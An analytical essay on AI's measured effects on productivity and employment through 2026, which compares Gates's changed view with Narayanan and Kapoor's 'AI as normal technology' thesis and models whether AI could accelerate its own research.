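In 2026, then, work that took 6.3 hours with AI would have taken 8.5 without it, a saving of 26%, which is close to what the more favourable experiments found. The total saving is small because workers don't use AI in about 94 of every 100 working hours. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes AI use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it, but there are very few tasks for which at least half of workers do. The latest reading in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, for August 2026, was slightly lower, with 5.3% of hours worked with AI and 2.1% saved.

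Bick and colleagues calculated in 2025 that saving 1.4% of hours could raise output per hour by 1.1%. The gain is smaller than the time saved because production also needs buildings and machines. At the same ratio, a 2.2% saving would mean a gain of about 1.7% since ChatGPT's release, or half a percentage point a year. The increase between 2024 and 2026 alone implies about 0.27 points a year.

On these numbers, AI may be having its effect sooner than computers did. Sichel's 0.26 points a year described computers six to twelve years after the IBM PC, while ChatGPT came out only four years ago. But the comparison is rough. Sichel worked from what firms had invested and assumed computers earned a normal return, whereas the AI figure relies on workers' own guesses about time saved, and the programmers METR studied guessed very badly. Workers may also spend the time they save on something that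 adds nothing to output.

### Is AI in the national figures yet?

In December 2026, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Productivity rose 2.4% over the year to that quarter.

A SmartBrief columnist argues that the gains from AI seen in experiments have reached the national economy. A year and a half earlier, the technology think tank ITIF reported in *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025) that the time workers reported saving had not led to a marked increase in official productivity figures.

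Growth of 2.4% is 0.9 points above the average for 2007 to 2019. If workers' reports are accurate, AI could account for between a third and a half of that difference. But AI can't be the main cause of the faster growth, because growth has averaged 2.3% since late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. AI's possible contribution is also too small to distinguish from ordinary error. The Bureau's preliminary estimate for the same year was 2.1%, so a single revision raised the figure by 0.3 points, slightly more than the 0.27 points that AI may now be adding each year.

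In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years, although 69% of their firms used it. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Executives might overlook a gain of 1 or 2%, so the survey is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

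The evidence on jobs is similar. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compared two rounds of a Census Bureau question about how AI had changed a firm's total employment over six months:

| Effect of AI on the firm's employment | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

AI improved greatly between the two winters, and many more firms were using it, yet the answers hardly changed. They count firms, not jobs, so they could miss large job cuts at a few big employers. Total hours worked nationally, which include those at big employers, rose by 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, slightly below the average of 0.4% a year since late 2019. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation is one possible cause, but the national figures can't separate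 its effect from that of other causes.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect larger effects soon. They predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Even the job cuts that executives predicted are far smaller than those implied by Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10 to 20%.

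### Two years and ten

People often explain this mixture of excitement and slow results with a saying they attribute to Gates. In the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, he wrote that people often expect too much of the next two years and too little of the next ten, according to WIST (2023), a collection of quotations. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider had already called the idea "a modern maxim" in 1965, though his version compared one year with "five or ten". Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) prints Licklider's version beside the one usually credited to Roy Amara, a forecaster who ran the Institute for the Future, and dates Amara's to 1978. The science writer Matt Ridley found it unclear when Amara first said it.

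Forecasts already described here provide a rough test:

| Forecast | Years ahead | Result | Fits the saying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965: components on a chip | 10 | Twice too high | No |
| IBM, 1981: sales of its PC | 5 | Far too low | No |
| Intel, 1989: clock speed | 11 | Six times too low | Yes |
| Intel, 2001: clock speed | 9 | Up to eight times too high | No |
| Zimmer, 2016: private car ownership nearly over in big cities | 9 | Far too high | No |
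| AI researchers, 2016: AI proves publishable theorems | 50 | About forty years too late | Yes |
| Amodei, 2025: AI's share of the industry's code | ½ | Far too high | Yes |
| Todd, 2025: score on FrontierMath | Under 2 | Far too low | No |

Only three of the eight forecasts fit the law, which is a poor result, although eight well-known forecasts are not a fair sample. The law's claim about the short run is more accurate if it is limited to AI's effects. Amodei and other company leaders expected firms to change faster than they did, while most forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities even a year or two ahead.

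Whether the half about the long run holds depends on the starting date. Someone who took Solow's 1987 remark as a verdict on computers would have underestimated the following decade, because productivity growth rose before the decade ended. In July 1996 Alan Greenspan, the head of America's central bank, told Congress that computers and related technologies had "fundamentally changed" the structure of the economy. Productivity growth was strong for the next eight years, then fell back to about its 1980s rate. Anyone who had expected the boom to last would have been too optimistic about the ten years after 2004.

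Selective memory also makes the saying seem more accurate. People repeat it about computers and the internet, which succeeded, but seldom about technologies that disappointed after both two years and ten. It is too early to test the second half of the saying on language models, since ChatGPT will not be ten years old until November 2032.

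## Is the microprocessor a good guide to what AI will do next?

Gates no longer applies to AI his saying that people overestimate the change that will come in two years and underestimate the change that will come in ten. In *Guest essay*, a shortened reprint of *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (August 2026), he repeats the saying but adds that with AI he sees "something different going on". By December he had rejected the comparison with personal computers altogether. Others still defend a version of that comparison, most prominently the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to follow roughly the course of electricity and the internet. Both sides accept that AI is improving quickly, but they disagree about how soon this will change work and daily life.

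### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. In their sense of the term, a normal technology can still transform the world, and electricity and the internet are both examples. They reject treating AI as "a separate species", an autonomous and perhaps superintelligent being to which the history of technology doesn't apply.

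They argue that progress happens in four stages: researchers improve the methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start using the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Most of the economic benefit comes at the end. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models raise only the first stage's limit. They therefore expected AI's largest effects to take decades, however quickly the models improved.

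*The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) includes medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI cuts the search to a month, patients wait a little over eight years instead of twelve. Making the search 48 times as fast makes the whole process only about 1.5 times as fast.

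People often mistake the view of AI as normal technology for a claim that AI is overrated. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had adopted the view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. The theory is about what happens after models improve, so a weak model is poor evidence for it, and AI's mathematical results of 2026 are poor evidence against it.

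Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the newest version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the models' abilities do. They say many heads of AI companies instead believe in "technological determinism", the idea that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, much as METR did that month. They think the obstacles can be changed, and in medicine they would ask whether regulators could redesign the trials.

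The record so far mostly supports them. By the autumn of 2026 AI was solving famous mathematical problems, yet its effects on jobs and productivity were still hard to find. But four years is a short time, and a technology could look like this until shortly before it had sudden, large effects.

### How Gates changed his mind

In 2023 Gates compared AI with the microprocessor and predicted that AI innovations would come faster. In August 2026 he wrote that analogies to the effects of past innovations "are misleading". On 4 December 2026, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he described the argument that AI's effect on society, like that of personal computers and the internet, will be "transformative, but neither radical nor rapid", and called that analogy "totally misleading".

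The letter doesn't strictly contradict the 2023 essay, because the essay compared rates of innovation and the letter is about effects on society. AI could advance faster than chips did and also have a different kind of effect. But Gates has changed his mind about whether speed is welcome. In August he wrote that he had always wished innovation could happen faster, but that with AI his feelings were "more complicated". *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that in the letter they had become "different".

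The technology itself seems to have changed Gates's view. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer's interviewer that recent improvements had far surpassed his expectations. In October he said on the podcast Decoder that AI had crossed a threshold in the past year, according to Huxiu's Chinese account of the interview, *比尔·盖茨最新访谈：AI 是有史以来最危险的技术* (2026). He complained that people outside the industry reason from history, dismissing new fears about jobs because earlier ones came to little.

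Gates rejects the analogy mainly because AI can replace thinking. When American farms mechanised, the children and grandchildren of farm workers found other jobs, in offices and elsewhere, and many of those jobs needed a human mind. If machines can do the new jobs too, Gates sees no comparable work for displaced workers to move into. He expects robots to start competing for some physical jobs, including in construction and hospitality, by the end of the decade.

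Machines have replaced some kinds of thinking before. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand, and spreadsheets later took over much of the arithmetic in accounting. People moved on to the parts of the work that machines could not do. Gates's argument holds only if AI takes over those parts too, and does so before workers can retrain. He allows for exceptions. For example, he expects cheaper software to create new demand for software engineers as long as people remain better at tasks such as design.

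He also thinks AI meets fewer barriers to adoption than earlier technologies did. AI is clearly easy to try, because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. It is less clear that reorganising work around AI, which is the slow part, will be any easier. Factory owners in 1900 could easily buy an electric motor, but most of the gain came after they had rebuilt the factory.

Gates's two reasons are stronger together. A motor could not redesign a factory, and a personal computer could not take over a clerk's job until someone had turned the job into a program. A system that thinks like a person could, in principle, join a firm as a new employee does, reading the same documents, asking the same colleagues and using the same software, so the firm would hardly have to reorganise. If AI becomes that good, the history of the dynamo will no longer be a very useful guide to what AI will do next.

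AI is not yet reliable enough to work as an employee without frequent checking. OpenAI estimated internally that, in its own staff's work, AI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that even an AI able to do an employee's whole job would need permission to prescribe drugs or sign off a bridge, and that customers would need someone to sue when it made a mistake.

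Gates cites early evidence from the labour market. After generative AI spread, employment fell among young workers in the jobs most exposed to it, but not among their older colleagues. Firms may have stopped hiring beginners because AI could do their work. They may also have cut back on hiring for other reasons, which would affect the young first. The difference between exposed and other jobs makes this second explanation less likely, but the exposed industries may have had other troubles.

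Mills (2026) made a more personal objection in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, arguing that people who invent the future have generally been bad at predicting it. The forecasts described earlier contain many such errors, but some overestimated progress and others underestimated it. These errors are a reason to distrust Gates's dates, but they have little bearing on whether AI can replace thinking.

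### Do twenty years fit the letter?

In the same October interview, Gates called 20 years "a reasonably safe number" for the transition to an age of abundance, though he said it could take less time or more, according to EconoTimes' *Gates Says AI Transition to Abundance Could Take About 20 Years*. Yet in August he had given the same figure for how long the personal computer took to significantly change how people worked, and had contrasted it with AI as the slower technology, as Good Morning America reported.

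The computer took 20 years to change work noticeably. Gates thinks that in the same amount of time, AI will bring society to a state in which machines produce most of what people want. He expects the main effects on work sooner, within roughly the next ten years. So he thinks AI will do far more than the computer did in about the same time.

That supports "radical" much better than "rapid". Twenty years from October 2026 is 2046, which is 24 years after ChatGPT's release. The same interval separated the first microprocessor from the rise in American productivity growth in the mid-1990s. But 20 years is short compared with the move out of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and about 4% in 1970. Over 70 years, a change on that scale happens mostly as children choose different work from their parents, whereas over 20 years it happens to people in the middle of their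 careers.

Gates also expects the harms to arrive before the benefits. He told Axios in August that "the good stuff is moving a bit slowly", while the bad, apart from robots, was imminent. There is good reason to expect this order, because a hospital needs evidence, training, insurance and often a regulator's approval to use AI, while a criminal using it to break into the hospital's computers needs none of these. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow down the people who respect them, so their theory may predict the spread of AI medicine fairly well but the spread of AI crime badly.

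The disagreement is therefore smaller than "totally misleading" implies. Gates wants new institutions because he thinks the existing ones are too slow for AI. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Both expect a turbulent period. They differ mainly on whether slow institutions will hold AI back or AI will overwhelm them.

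### Can AI speed up its own progress?

Gates wrote in the letter that there is "no limit" to how much better than people AI can become, and he mentioned models' growing ability to improve themselves. That ability is the basis of the feedback argument that better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI sooner. If the argument is right, no earlier technology is a reliable guide to how fast AI will improve.

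But computers also helped to improve computers. Engineers laid out Intel's 4004 by hand, while designers of later chips relied on software to place and connect far more transistors than anyone could draw. Kurzweil based his law of accelerating returns on this sort of feedback loop. Even so, transistor counts kept doubling at the same rate.

A simple model shows what a loop needs in order to accelerate. Let r be the number of times AI's efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and its output of research grows in step with its efficiency. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work as the previous doubling did, but the AI doing it is now 2^r times as productive. So

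time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1 − r)

If r is 1.3, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, and progress slows even though AI does all the work. At r = 1.3, if the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about five years and four months, which is impossible, so some other limit would have to slow progress before then.

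Chips would have passed this test easily. Over the roughly four decades Bloom and colleagues studied, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which makes r roughly 5. That estimate is too high, since some of the progress came from spending on factories. Even so, returns to research were evidently high enough for chip progress to accelerate. The loop was weak because computers did too little of the research. They took over drawing and checking, but people still had to invent new kinds of transistor, and each generation needed a new or refitted factory.

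AI could close that gap. It can already write most of a laboratory's code and run many of its experiments. A company has to find and train each new engineer, but it can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow. A software improvement also reaches every copy within days, while a new chip design takes years to reach customers. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help, is the best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. But a single doubling of the pace doesn't show that it will keep rising, because a better tool can also give a one-off gain.

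It is hard to tell whether r is above 1 for AI, because the answer depends on what counts as research effort. Training methods become about three times as efficient each year, which is 1.6 doublings. If the effort that matters is skilled labour and it doubles every year, r is 1.6, which implies runaway progress. If it is the compute available for experiments, and this grows fivefold a year as training compute does, effort doubles 2.3 times a year and r is 0.7, which implies a gradual slowdown.

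Experiments may be the most important limit on how fast AI can improve. Researchers rarely know in advance which idea will work, and some ideas that help small models fail on large ones. If waiting for experiments takes up 40% of a project, a researcher who did everything else instantly would finish only 2.5 times as fast, unless the experiments also changed. Better AI might reduce the experimentation needed by choosing more promising ideas or learning more from small tests. How much this could speed up research is probably the biggest unknown in the argument.

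Money limits the supply of compute. If companies could no longer afford to use more chips each year or run them for longer, effective compute would grow only through better chips (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better training methods (a factor of 3), for a total of 4.2 a year instead of 15. To make up the difference, training methods would have to improve almost elevenfold a year, which is slightly more than two years of progress at the current rate. AI would have to provide this extra speed while researchers had fewer additional machines to experiment on.

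Chip factories and large power stations take years to build, even for companies with plenty of money. If a data centre that uses one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, increased its power use 3.5-fold a year, it would need 150 gigawatts after four years. That is nearly a third of the average electricity consumption of the United States. The current growth in compute therefore can't continue for many more years without far more efficient chips. A feedback loop in software could continue on existing machines, at least for a time, which is why the value of r matters so much.

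Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and propose to study it, but they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Even if it did, their main claim could still hold, because automating research inside a laboratory speeds up the first stage of the process, while the clinical trial still takes eight years. They would be wrong if the resulting systems became good enough to do the later stages as well.

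### What would count against each view

Both views are hard to refute as stated. If AI's effects come slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that institutions held it back, and Gates can say that his 20 years are not over. The table suggests tests, with illustrative thresholds, that could count against one view or the other well before 2046.

| Observation | By | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves more than 10% of American work hours, up from 2.2% in mid-2026 | End of 2029 | Normal technology |
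| American output per hour grows by more than 4% a year for three years running | End of 2030 | Normal technology |
| AI clearly beats teams of trained people at forecasting elections | End of 2028 | Part of the 2025 essay |
| Models match professionals in tests of most desk work, but AI saves less than 4% of work hours | End of 2029 | Gates |
| The share of Americans in work barely changes, even among young people in exposed jobs | End of 2031 | Gates |
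| No robots compete for ordinary construction or hotel jobs | End of 2030 | Gates, on robots |
| AI does nearly all the research at a leading laboratory, but models improve no faster than in 2026 | End of 2028 | The feedback argument |
| The pace of improvement doubles again while compute grows more slowly | End of 2028 | The view that compute limits the loop |

The thresholds for work hours come from the recent trend. The share of work hours that AI saves has grown by about a third of a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would reach 3.4% by the end of 2029. More than 10% would mean that firms had changed their habits far faster than they did with computers. Productivity growth averaged only about 3% a year even in the good years from 1995 to 2004.

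In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. By July 2026 AI had matched skilled forecasters on one benchmark, so this prediction is at some risk of failing. If it failed, their belief that people will keep up with AI at such tasks would look weaker, but their argument about slow institutions would not be affected.

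Government action could distort several of these tests. According to Fried, Gates wants Congress to change tax laws that favour automation over employment and to consider reserving some jobs for people, including teaching. If Congress did so and employment then held up, his forecast would look wrong partly because Congress had acted on it. Conversely, faster clinical trials would bring AI's benefits sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts. Software companies offer a cleaner test than hospitals or schools because they don't need permission to let AI write their code. If they also take many years to reorganise around AI, it will be hard to attribute the delay to regulation.
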